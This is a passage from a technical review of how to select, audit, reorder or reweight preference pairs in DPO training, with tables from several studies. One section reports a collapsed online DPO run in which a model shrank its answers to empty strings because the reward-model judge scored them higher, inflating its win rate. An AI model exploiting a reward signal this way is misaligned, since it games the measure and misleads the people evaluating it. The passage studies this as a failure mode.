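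This shows that most of the hardest 40% do not have reversed labels, but it is a weak test of whether errors cause the harm. Suppose 10% of the labels in the dataset are wrong and all of those pairs are in the hardest 40%, which would then contain 700 wrong labels among 2,800 pairs. Flipping all 2,800 would correct the 700 and corrupt the other 2,100, tripling the number of errors. The win rate would probably fall even if the original 700 errors had caused all of the harm. Flipping only the hardest few per cent would have been more informative.

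They also tried two standard remedies for noisy labels on UltraFeedback. In one, they flipped labels that the reward model ArmoRM identified as wrong. The other, label smoothing, treats every label as having a 60% chance of being right:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.6\log\sigma(m) - 0.4\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest at a margin of 0.41, so minimizing it does not push any pair's margin beyond that. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

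| Training | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| DPO with flipping | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 16.2 |
| DPO with smoothing | 15.2 | 10.2 | 17.7 | 15.7 |

Neither remedy changes any score by more than a point, whereas Selective DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores to 27.1 and 24.9. Gao and colleagues take this as further evidence that difficult pairs are not necessarily errors. But smoothing treats every pair alike, so it can't identify the mislabelled ones, and it assumes a 40% error rate that is probably far too high for this dataset.

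If a developer flips every label that a judge disputes, the dataset ends up with the judge's labels and so with the judge's error rate. For example, if 90% of the original labels are right and the judge is right 80% of the time, flipping lowers the share of correct labels from 90% to 80%.

| Judge's verdict | Share of pairs | Labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | 74% | 2.7% |
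| Disagrees with the label | 26% | 31% |

Flipping the disputed labels would raise the overall error rate from 10% to 20%. Removing the disputed pairs would cut it to 2.7%, but would also discard correct pairs amounting to 18% of the dataset. Flipping could therefore bring only a small gain even if label errors do a good deal of harm.

### Removing pairs that several judges dispute

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data. Several have two versions, one that removes suspect pairs and one that swaps their chosen and rejected answers. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on cleaned and uncleaned versions of four datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety, and HelpSteer2, a later version of HelpSteer. The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to each trained model's answers.

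| Cleaning method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
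| Smallest reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |

Removing pairs beats flipping them in 11 of these 12 comparisons, as the calculation above suggests. Of the methods in the table, only the majority vote improves on the uncleaned data for all four datasets when it removes pairs.

The reward-gap method is the closest of these to selection by validation loss. It trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and removes the pairs with the lowest average margins. Yeh and Li tried removing 10% to 40% of the pairs and reported the best result, but the outside committee still scored higher every time. This supports using judges that did not learn from the dataset. However, the comparison may overstate the committee's advantage, because its members and the model that scored the answers are all reward models.

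As a partial check, GPT-4o compared the models trained with and without majority-vote removal. It judged the model trained with removal to be at least as good on 65% to 77% of prompts. These figures overstate the improvement because they include ties, so an equally good model would also score above 50%.

Yeh and Li also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had disputed and 50 that it had kept. Many of the disputed pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request to list product descriptions with no data supplied. These pairs belong in a third category, besides mislabelled and hard, because both responses may be poor examples to learn from, whichever one is labelled as preferred.

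Their advice on how much to remove is less convincing. They say removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, but on UltraFeedback the reward-gap method produced a lower average reward than no cleaning at every rate they tried, from 3.99 with 10% removed to 3.73 with 40%. They also acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many good pairs each method removes.

### What a developer loses by discarding hard pairs

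The clearest sign that discarding pairs can hurt performance comes from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gao and colleagues' models answered correctly. All the preference training used UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO, all pairs | Selective DPO, 50% | Selective DPO, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.71 | 30.40 | 14.48 | 28.58 |
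| Llama-3-8B | 50.57 | 54.81 | 48.75 | |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.93 | 44.43 | 43.67 | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.43 | 82.79 | 80.44 | |

Ordinary DPO lowers Mistral's GSM8K score by ten points, and keeping only the easier half of the pairs lowers it by another sixteen. Gao and colleagues give two reasons. Mathematical pairs are often among the hard ones, so the rule removes them. They also found that the model often reached the right answer but wrote it in a conversational style, which counts as wrong because GSM8K requires a fixed format for the final answer.

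The other results for Mistral fit the explanation about format. On two multiple-choice tests, where the style of a written answer doesn't matter, the same model scored higher than the one trained with ordinary DPO, with 59.3% against 57.4% on MMLU and 65.3% against 61.2% on ARC. Re-marking the GSM8K answers with a program that accepts any format would show how much mathematical ability the model really lost.

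Gemma and Qwen show little or no such loss. Gao and colleagues cite Gemma as evidence that a larger model avoids the problem, but Qwen has about as many parameters as Mistral and lost only 2.4 points. Mistral's collapse is unusual, but Llama also did worse than with ordinary DPO. It lost six points, which is too many to attribute to chance on a test with about 1,300 problems.

Adding the next-hardest tenth of the dataset, about 6,100 pairs, nearly doubled Mistral's score. It also raised the average over six tests from 58.4% to 62.1%, above ordinary DPO's 60.5%. The 50% cut-off worked well for chat win rates, but it discarded pairs that improved results on these tests.

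### Adding a second source

A second, independent opinion can separate many of the pairs that loss alone can't. For example, a pair with $p = 0.05$ in a dataset with 10% wrong labels has a 68% chance of being mislabelled. If a judge who is right 80% of the time agrees with the label, the chance falls to 35%, and if the judge disagrees, it rises to 89%. BeeS similarly combines two margins, but to find the pairs most likely to be labelled correctly. A second opinion helps less if it shares a bias with the first, such as a bias toward long answers.

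The alignment-potential score described earlier, from *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, uses a second source to find pairs that have a clear winner but that the model has not yet learned. It compares the sizes of the external and implicit margins, though it began as a signed difference, the external margin minus the implicit one.

A signed gap can give a mislabelled pair a very high score. In one such pair, a reward model scored the wrong answer 6.2 higher than the right one, so the wrong answer was labelled as the chosen response. The language model being trained had a margin of −5.5, meaning it scored the right answer higher. The signed gap is $6.2 - (-5.5) = 11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Taking the absolute value of each margin first gives $6.2 - 5.5 = 0.7$, which is below the average of about 1.3 for that score. When GPT-4 re-judged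 the top tenth of pairs by each score, it agreed with the labels noticeably more often for the pairs selected using absolute values.

In a selection test, instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models were trained on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher, respectively, than with a random 40%. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Most of the training used SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO's implicit margins come from length-normalised probabilities, so they aren't zero at the start of training.

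The score mostly avoids the problem of telling mislabelled pairs from hard ones. If the reward model in the example had been right and the language model wrong, the score would still have been 0.7, so the rule also skips pairs that could correct a model's confident mistakes.

Taking the absolute value of the external margin can also hide mislabelled pairs. In the datasets used for these tests, the reward model also assigned the labels, so its margin could never be negative. If the labels came from elsewhere, a pair that the reward model scores at −6 would have an external margin of 6 and might rank near the top, although it is probably mislabelled. A developer using such data should keep the sign and first set aside the pairs with negative margins.

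### Whether other data can reduce the loss

An older idea brings in held-out data as the second source. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to speed up the training of classifiers without selecting mislabelled examples. They train a small model on a held-out set and record its loss on every training example, which they call the irreducible loss. During training, they draw a large batch at random and keep the tenth with the highest reducible loss:

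$$\text{reducible loss} = \text{loss under the current model} - \text{irreducible loss}$$

The score is highest for an example that the current model gets wrong but a model trained on similar data gets right. An easy example scores low because the current model's loss on it is already low. A mislabelled example also scores low, because a model can't learn to predict a random error from other data, so both models have a high loss on it.

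To test this, Mindermann and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in several image datasets. Selecting by high loss picked far more of the corrupted examples than random selection did. On CIFAR-10, final accuracy was 28% with high-loss selection, compared with 85% with random selection and 91% with selection by reducible loss.

They also tried keeping the tenth with the lowest irreducible loss, which reached only 62%. Irreducible loss is close to Gao and colleagues' validation loss, since both come from a model trained on other data. The result is therefore another reason not to keep only the very easiest examples, though it comes from image classification and doesn't test keeping the easier half.

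Zhang and colleagues use a version of this score for preference pairs, the loss difference. Four invented pairs show what it can and can't detect.

| Pair | Current loss | Loss after training on held-out pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with many other maths pairs held out | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Filipino translation, with almost no Filipino held out | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Reversed label | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.3 |
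| Easy and already learned | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The score picks out the addition pair, which loss alone couldn't do. But the translation pair scores much like the reversed one, because the small model learns little about either from the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues saw the same effect when they made some image classes rare. Their method selected somewhat fewer examples from those classes than random selection would have. They suggest training the small model on a balanced held-out set if every group matters equally. For preference data, that would mean holding out enough pairs in each language and subject.

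### Auditing the discard pile

All of these scores leave the actual error rate unknown, and no amount of analysis of the existing labels will supply it. Pan and colleagues note that error rates which vary from example to example generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone. Their method needs a small set of clean labels, which they suggest getting from experts or from repeated annotation. A developer who plans to drop hard pairs can collect the same kind of evidence first:

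1. Sort the dataset by topic and language, then divide each group into bands by loss. The top bands should be narrow, because the error rate is likely to rise fastest there.
2. Draw about 100 pairs at random from each band in each group. Include a sample of the pairs that the rule would keep, since a scorer's systematic mistakes can hide errors there.
3. Ask people, or a judge that had no part in the original labels or the scoring, to pick the better response. Hide the label and the loss, and shuffle the order of the responses. Allow the answers "no real difference" and "unusable prompt".
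4. Estimate the error rate in each band among pairs that have a clear winner.
5. Drop, correct or keep each band according to that estimate.

Sampling by topic matters partly because labelling errors do more damage in some topics than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that random label noise reduced reward models' accuracy more on reasoning and hard chat than on safety. For mathematics and code, the developer can often check the answer by running a program, which is more reliable than using a judge.

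The auditor's own mistakes need a correction in step 4. If the auditor is wrong at a rate $r$ and disagrees with a share $d$ of the labels, the estimated error rate is

$$e = \frac{d - r}{1 - 2r}$$

Suppose the auditor disagrees with 34% of the labels in a band. If the auditor is wrong 15% of the time, the estimated label error rate is 27%. If it is wrong 29% of the time, as the reward model of Cui and colleagues was when measured against human labels, the estimate is only 12%. The developer can estimate the auditor's error rate, $r$, by having it judge pairs whose correct labels are already known. With a sample of 100 pairs, the disagreement rate has a sampling error of up to 5 points. Correcting for the auditor's mistakes magnifies that error, and the effect is larger for a weaker auditor, so a weak auditor requires a larger sample.

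This invented audit shows how the decisions might come out for two topics:

| Loss quantile | General chat, error rate | Decision | Mathematics, error rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.80 | 8% | Keep | 3% | Keep |
| 0.80–0.95 | 30% | Drop | 5% | Keep |
| 0.95–1.00 | 70% | Relabel | 12% | Check answers, then keep |

Flipping a whole band helps only if more than half of its labels are wrong, and if 70% are wrong, flipping still leaves 30% wrong. Relabelling is better when the band is small enough to make it practical. The hardest 5% of UltraFeedback is about 3,000 pairs, which a team of labellers or a committee of reward models can relabel. The developer should drop pairs with unusable prompts, whatever their labels, and pairs where the auditors see no real difference between the two responses.

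A low error rate is a good reason not to discard a band as noise, but it doesn't prove that the trainee will benefit from training on that band. If Gao and colleagues are right about capacity, even correctly labelled mathematics pairs may be too hard for a small model. The developer can check by comparing a model trained with those bands to one trained without them, on both mathematics and chat.

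## Ordering, reweighting or rerouting hard pairs instead of dropping them

If an audit shows that most of the hard pairs on a topic have correct labels, the developer has good reason to keep them, even if ordinary DPO trains badly on them. The developer can save them for late in training, give them less weight in the loss, or use a different loss for them.

### Training from easy to hard

Curriculum learning trains a model on easy examples before hard ones. Curri-DPO (Pattnaik et al., 2024) applies this to DPO, using prompts with four ranked responses. The best response forms an easy pair with the worst, a medium pair with the third-best and a hard pair with the second-best. Each difficulty level has its own training stage, and the model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. The method ranks pairs only within each prompt, so one prompt's easy pair may be harder than another's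 hard pair.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, score all the pairs on one scale of difficulty. The model answers each prompt before any preference training, and a small embedding model measures whether that answer is closer in meaning to the chosen response or the rejected one. The closer it is to the rejected response, the harder the pair. They trained three models to refuse harmful requests, using about 11,000 pairs. A judge model had confirmed that the chosen response in each pair was safe and the rejected one unsafe, so reversed labels should be rare.

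The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three safety benchmarks and three training runs. All the methods used the same number of training steps, except the last, which used slightly fewer on Yi.

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Sequential | Easiest to hardest | Fixed | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
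| Growing pool | Random draws from a pool that gradually admits harder pairs | Fixed | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Updated | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, with a growing pool in each | Updated | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

Sorting alone lowered the average rate by 4.2 points, compared with 13.6 for Staged-Competence, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose.

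The growing pool does more than change the order. Give each pair a rank $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If the pool starts very small, then after a fraction $t$ of training it contains the easiest $\sqrt{t}$ of the pairs. A pair enters at $t = d^2$, and its expected number of appearances, relative to ordinary random sampling, is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs appear twice as often as usual and the hardest almost never. The hardest tenth of the data gets about 1% of the draws, or 3% in the staged version, where each third of the data has its own pool. Some of the benefit could therefore come from training less on hard pairs, which is a mild form of dropping them.

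Updating the reference model also by itself resets every implicit margin to zero, so the model can drift further from where it started. With Staged-Competence, the raw log-probability gap between safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times its size under DPO. Ordinary DPO with a lower beta would also allow more drift, so it would be a useful control.

### Why order alone may add little in one pass

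The models in this experiment saw each pair about five times, whereas many DPO runs make only one pass. In a single pass with a small learning rate, order has a limited effect. Suppose a model trains on pair 1 and then pair 2 with learning rate $\eta$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the two gradients at the starting weights, and $H_2$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the second pair's loss, then

$$\theta_2 \approx \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

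Reversing the order changes only the last term, which is proportional to the square of the learning rate. These terms add up over thousands of steps, but they don't necessarily make it better to start with the easy pairs.

Sorting can have a larger effect through the learning-rate schedule. Most runs reduce the learning rate towards zero, so the pairs at the end change the model least. Ignoring any warm-up, the last tenth of the run accounts for 1% of the learning rate summed over all steps with a linear decline, and about 0.2% with a cosine one. Training from easy to hard on such a schedule therefore gives the hardest pairs so little influence that they are nearly dropped.

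If the learning rate stays high, sorting pairs from easy to hard can make mislabelled pairs more harmful, because the model has already learned the opposite preference from the easier pairs before it trains on them. A pair whose margin has fallen to −2.5 has a gradient factor of 0.92, compared with 0.5 if the model had seen it first. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that excluding hard pairs matters more than the order of the rest.

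Sorting also fills each batch with pairs of similar difficulty. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, tested this effect on four small models, using about 8,000 Anthropic HH pairs and margins based on raw log-probabilities. Length-controlled win rates against the starting models averaged 52.7% when each batch had similar margins, 54.2% with random batches and 57.3% when each batch had the widest possible mix of margins. The gain over random batches is surprisingly large, given that the mixed batches had only 7–8% more variance in their margins.

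Ru and colleagues also removed about 6% of the pairs as noisy or ambiguous. This raised win rates by an average of 2.8 points with random batches but only 0.9 with mixed ones. If the result holds up, mixing the batches achieves much of what filtering does without discarding any pairs. A developer who wants a curriculum can get some of the same variety by shuffling within broad stages instead of sorting pair by pair.

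### Imitating the chosen response

MixDPO, which Pang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, keeps the hard pairs but uses a different loss for them. It defines difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings, which come with the dataset. The model first trains with DPO on the pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, from the largest gap to the smallest. It then trains on the chosen responses of the remaining pairs with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate a given text. For a chosen response of $T$ tokens, the loss is

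$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\,|\,x, y_{w,<t})$$

In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs fall below the threshold, about 12% of the data.

These pairs are near-ties, and DPO is badly suited to them. Suppose the chosen answer to a question is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the rejected one is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability relative to the chosen one's, although both are good. Because the answers share most of their words, lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's, an effect known as likelihood displacement. SFT raises the probability of the chosen answer and has no term for the rejected one. It may also make the rejected answer more likely, which does no harm when the two are equally good.

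The table adds MixDPO and a second dataset to the earlier AlpacaEval 2 comparison. It gives the length-controlled win rate first and the raw win rate second.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Selective DPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 9.4 / 16.8 | 8.9 / 30.4 | 14.4 / 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.1 / 4.7 | 3.9 / 5.5 | 7.7 / 6.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 2.4 / 3.6 | 3.1 / 5.6 | 3.5 / 5.6 |
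| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | 2.9 / 12.2 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 9.2 / 20.6 |

The Argilla comparison is the strongest evidence for MixDPO, because Pang and colleagues tuned every method over the same five learning rates. For Llama and Mistral on UltraFeedback, they used another team's DPO models, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gain. The gain also doesn't hold on Arena-Hard for Llama on UltraFeedback, where MixDPO scored 16.6% and DPO scored 20.4%.

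After the same DPO stage, Pang and colleagues also compared imitating the 7,387 hard pairs with dropping them. Imitation clearly raised Llama's length-controlled win rate but not its raw win rate. They say this SFT stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce long answers, so some of the benefit may come from a change in style rather than from what the model learned from the hard pairs.

The method is very sensitive to how many pairs it sends to SFT. Raising the threshold to 1.0 sends 18,653 pairs there and lowers Llama's length-controlled win rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, with 30,653 pairs, the length-controlled rate is 3.8% and the raw win rate is 2.6%, below the 10.2% the model had before preference training. SFT alone on all the chosen responses gave a length-controlled win rate of 0.3%. UltraFeedback's chosen responses are only the best of a few candidates, so many are poor examples to imitate.

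Which pairs go to SFT also matters. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth with the next-hardest, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, slightly below DPO's. This erased the method's advantage over DPO on that measure, though they present the result as a sign of robustness because the model still matches the baselines. The swapped groups are adjacent in the ranking, so such a large drop is odd, and repeated runs would show how much of it is chance. Two other measures of difficulty, a reward model's margin and the embedding distance between the responses, also gave length-controlled win rates below DPO's, though with a learning rate a tenth as high.

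MixDPO may protect abilities that dropping hard pairs can damage. On GSM8K, the Mistral model scored 38.5% both before preference training and after MixDPO, compared with 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of only 200 problems and a sampling error of about 3 points. The gap is still encouraging because Selective DPO also lowered Mistral's GSM8K score in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

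Developers who copy this method should give the SFT stage its own learning-rate schedule. If SFT is the last 12% of a single cosine schedule, it gets about 0.3% of the learning rate summed over all training steps and will barely affect the model.

An older method, *Mixed Preference Optimization* (2024), uses reinforcement learning for the hard pairs. It first trains with DPO on the pairs whose responses get very different scores from a reward model. The resulting model then serves as the reference for reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs. Reinforcement learning uses only the prompts from these pairs, so their labels don't affect that stage. However, the developer has to run a second, more expensive kind of training, and the result depends on the reward model.

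### Changing the weight on each pair

Reweighting keeps every pair in ordinary DPO training but changes how hard each one pushes the model. One way is label smoothing, described earlier. For an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a gradient factor of $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. Smoothing therefore subtracts the same amount from every pair's factor, whatever its margin. FocalPO, by Liu and colleagues, multiplies the loss by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, which changes the factor to

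$$p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1+\gamma\log p)$$

Applied to the three invented pairs from earlier, these formulas give:

| Pair | Margin | DPO | Smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Smoothing, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −2.5 | 0.924 | 0.824 | 0.524 | 0.708 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.445 |
| A | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.019 | −0.281 | 0.118 |

Developers use label smoothing to protect against wrong labels, but it makes misranked pairs more influential relative to easy ones. With 10% smoothing, pair C has 43 times the influence of pair A, compared with about 8 times without smoothing, because smoothing removes most of pair A's influence. With 40% smoothing, pair A's factor is negative, so training shrinks its margin. Smoothing mainly stops margins from growing beyond a limit, which is 2.2 at 10% and 0.41 at 40%. This helps explain why smoothing made so little difference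 when Gao and colleagues tried it.

The right value of $\varepsilon$ is also hard to know. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20–40% of preference data. Another correction, which makes the average loss on noisy labels equal the loss on clean ones, *adds* $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to every factor. Like smoothing, it does not treat the suspicious pairs differently from the rest.

Liu and colleagues describe FocalPO's weights as a bell-shaped curve that peaks at margins close to zero. But with their $\gamma$ of 0.05, the peak is at a margin of about −2.2, and moving it to zero would take a $\gamma$ of about 0.42. FocalPO's improvement over DPO therefore came from a modest change in emphasis and is little evidence of what ignoring misranked pairs altogether would do. SimPO, which doesn't have FocalPO's weighting factor, came within about a point of its length-controlled win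 rate on both models.

Changing beta separately for each pair is riskier. In *β-DPO*, Wu and colleagues raised beta for pairs with above-average margins and lowered it for those below average. On a mixture of Anthropic HH pairs and pairs with much weaker rejected responses, this reduced the win rate from 29.2% to 16.8%. Setting one beta for each batch, based on the batch's average margin, raised the win rate to 34.9%. They found that adjusting beta for each pair spread the margins out, which made the outliers more extreme.

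Even for whole batches, it is unclear whether beta should go up or down when the average margin is high. Wu and colleagues raise it, while Qu and colleagues lower it when the average exceeds a target. Both groups report gains over a fixed beta.

### Choosing pairs within each batch

A fixed selection relies on scores computed before training, but a pair's difficulty can change as the model learns. The *β-DPO* filter, which keeps 80% of each batch and favours pairs near the average margin, scores each pair again when it comes up. From the running mean $M_0$ and standard deviation $s$ of the current model's margins, it gives a pair with margin $m$ the sampling weight

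$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(m-M_0)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

If the running mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, the weights are 0.92 for pair B, 0.32 for pair A and 0.01 for pair C. Pair C will almost certainly be left out unless the batch contains many other outliers.

Early in training, every margin is near zero, so the filter can't separate pairs as well as it can later. In a run with several epochs, a pair skipped in the first can return in the second if its margin has moved closer to the average. But Wu and colleagues train for only one epoch on Anthropic HH, so the filter still drops pairs permanently, although it selects them during training.

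Adjusting beta alone raised the win rate by 1.0 point on the smallest model, which has 410 million parameters, and by 3.7 points on the largest, which has 2.8 billion. The filter's gains, given earlier, were larger than these on the smallest model and smaller on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that small models need filtering more because they have less capacity. Filtering and adjusting beta together raised the win rate by 4.0 points on the smallest model and 5.6 points on the largest.

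*Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* describes SamS, a 2025 successor that learns which pairs to choose. The main model first processes the whole batch. A small network then uses the model's internal activations to predict how useful each pair will be, and the model trains only on the highest-scoring pairs. The network learns from whether the loss falls from one batch to the next, and from a second signal that favours pairs with large current margins and chosen responses to which the model assigns low probability. The paper reports gains of 5.5–8.4% over other methods on AlpacaEval 2 with length control.

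The first signal may be very noisy. It sums $e^{\text{loss}}$ over the batch, and each pair contributes $1 + e^{-m}$, which is 1.1 for pair A and 13.2 for pair C. One badly misranked pair in the next batch can therefore hide any progress the model has made. The second signal favours pairs the model already ranks correctly, so SamS may skip many of the hard pairs that a developer wanted to keep.

### Comparing the options with dropping pairs

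Selective DPO takes a lot of compute, mainly because of its six scorers, while several of the alternatives need no scorer. Pang and colleagues report that computing its losses takes 20 minutes on eight H100s, compared with 40 minutes for a full training run, but the 20 minutes probably doesn't include training the scorers. The table uses the earlier estimate of about four epochs of DPO. The last column describes a pair with a reversed label and a very negative implicit margin.

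| Option | Extra computation | Main extra settings | Effect on a mislabelled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO | About four epochs of DPO | Share of pairs to keep | Usually removes it |
| Easy-to-hard order, using the same scores | About four epochs | None | Trains on it last, when its gradient factor is high |
| Staged-Competence | One generated answer per prompt, plus embeddings | Number of stages, epochs per stage, size of the first pool | May train on it less often |
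| MixDPO | None if the dataset has ratings | Rating threshold | Imitates the worse response if the ratings are close, otherwise uses DPO |
| Label smoothing | None | Assumed error rate | Reduces its factor by a fixed amount |
| FocalPO | None | Exponent $\gamma$ | Reduces its factor by about a quarter at a margin of −2.5 |
| *β-DPO* filter | None, and saves up to a tenth of the training computation | Share of each batch to keep, speed of the running averages | Usually skips it once its margin is far below average |
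| SamS | A small extra network, but fewer backward passes | Pairs kept per batch, balance of the two signals, exploration strength | Tends to skip it, because its margin is low |

If many of the hardest pairs are mislabelled, removing or relabelling them is safer than reordering or reweighting them, because the model still learns from a wrong label, even at a lower weight. SFT on these pairs can be worse than DPO if the chosen response is bad. For the ferry pair described earlier, SFT would teach the model to add unrequested travel writing.

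SFT is better suited to near-ties whose chosen responses are good enough to imitate. It's a poor substitute for DPO when the model needs to learn why the rejected response is wrong, as in the long addition problem. For such pairs, a developer who has checked the labels can try ordinary DPO in a late stage with its own learning-rate schedule, mixing in some easier pairs so the batches stay varied.

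## Testing whether a selection helped

Dropping hard pairs, reordering them or giving them a different loss helps only if the finished model is better than it would otherwise have been. Beating a model trained on the full dataset is weak evidence of that, because a smaller dataset also shortens the training run and gives the developer an extra setting to tune, its size. Both can raise the win rate even if the selected pairs are no better than the rest. The easiest safeguard is to compare against a model trained on a random subset of the same size, and an experiment from April 2026 shows how strong that baseline can be.

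### Random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested selection in online DPO, where the pairs come from the model being trained rather than a fixed dataset. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a rule picks which pairs of responses to label, and a judge labels them. The model trains on those pairs and then writes responses to the next batch of prompts.

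One study compared random choice with a form of active preference learning, which tries to spend the labelling budget on the most informative pairs. The method first keeps the prompts where the model is most uncertain, as measured by the low probability it gives its own responses. From the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. Once labelled, these pairs are very easy for the model if the judge agrees with its ranking, and very hard if the judge disagrees, because the model has then misranked them by a large margin.

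The four models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate the chosen responses in 10,000 examples, from UltraFeedback or from the harmless or helpful part of Anthropic HH. It then trained for 625 steps with online DPO and LoRA, with three seeds per setting. The judges were three sizes of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (trained for safety). The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the finished model.

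The table shows some of the results. The win rate is the percentage of answers that the judge preferred to those of the same model before DPO, and is given with its standard deviation across seeds. The last two columns give the average change in accuracy, in points, on standard benchmarks.

| Data, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
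| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 ± 2.7 | 51.6 ± 1.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 10.5 | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9 ± 3.2 | 61.5 ± 1.7 | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
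| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | −1.6 | −0.4 |

On harmlessness, active selection and random choice each had the higher win rate in six of the 12 combinations of judge and model. On UltraFeedback, random choice had the higher win rate in six of nine. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit, but with GPT-5 judges it did worse than random choice in all six comparisons on harmlessness and UltraFeedback, by 3 to 19 points. Active selection was also about 20 times slower, taking 181 seconds per round of selection and training, compared with 9 for random choice.

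The large standard deviations come from runs that collapsed. In one run with Gemma and the Beaver judge, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. The win rate was then above 70%, because the reward model scored an empty answer higher than the original model's. For Gemma with Beaver and random choice, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9, which fits one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing.

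Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent such collapses in fragile models. It did so for Gemma on harmlessness, but on UltraFeedback with the Skywork judge, Gemma and Qwen3 lost more than 9 points of accuracy on average with either method. Three seeds are too few to compare how often rare failures occur with each method.

These results don't show that selection fails on fixed datasets. In online DPO, all the candidates come from the current model and the rule chooses pairs before seeing their labels, so it can't remove labelling errors. A fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback contains answers from many models and some wrong labels, so a good rule has more to remove. The experiment also tested only one rule, which takes pairs from both ends of the range, so it doesn't test keeping the easy half or the middle. It does show that a plausible argument and a high win rate aren't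 enough to establish that a rule helps without a random control, repeated runs and a test of other abilities.

### Fewer pairs and fewer updates

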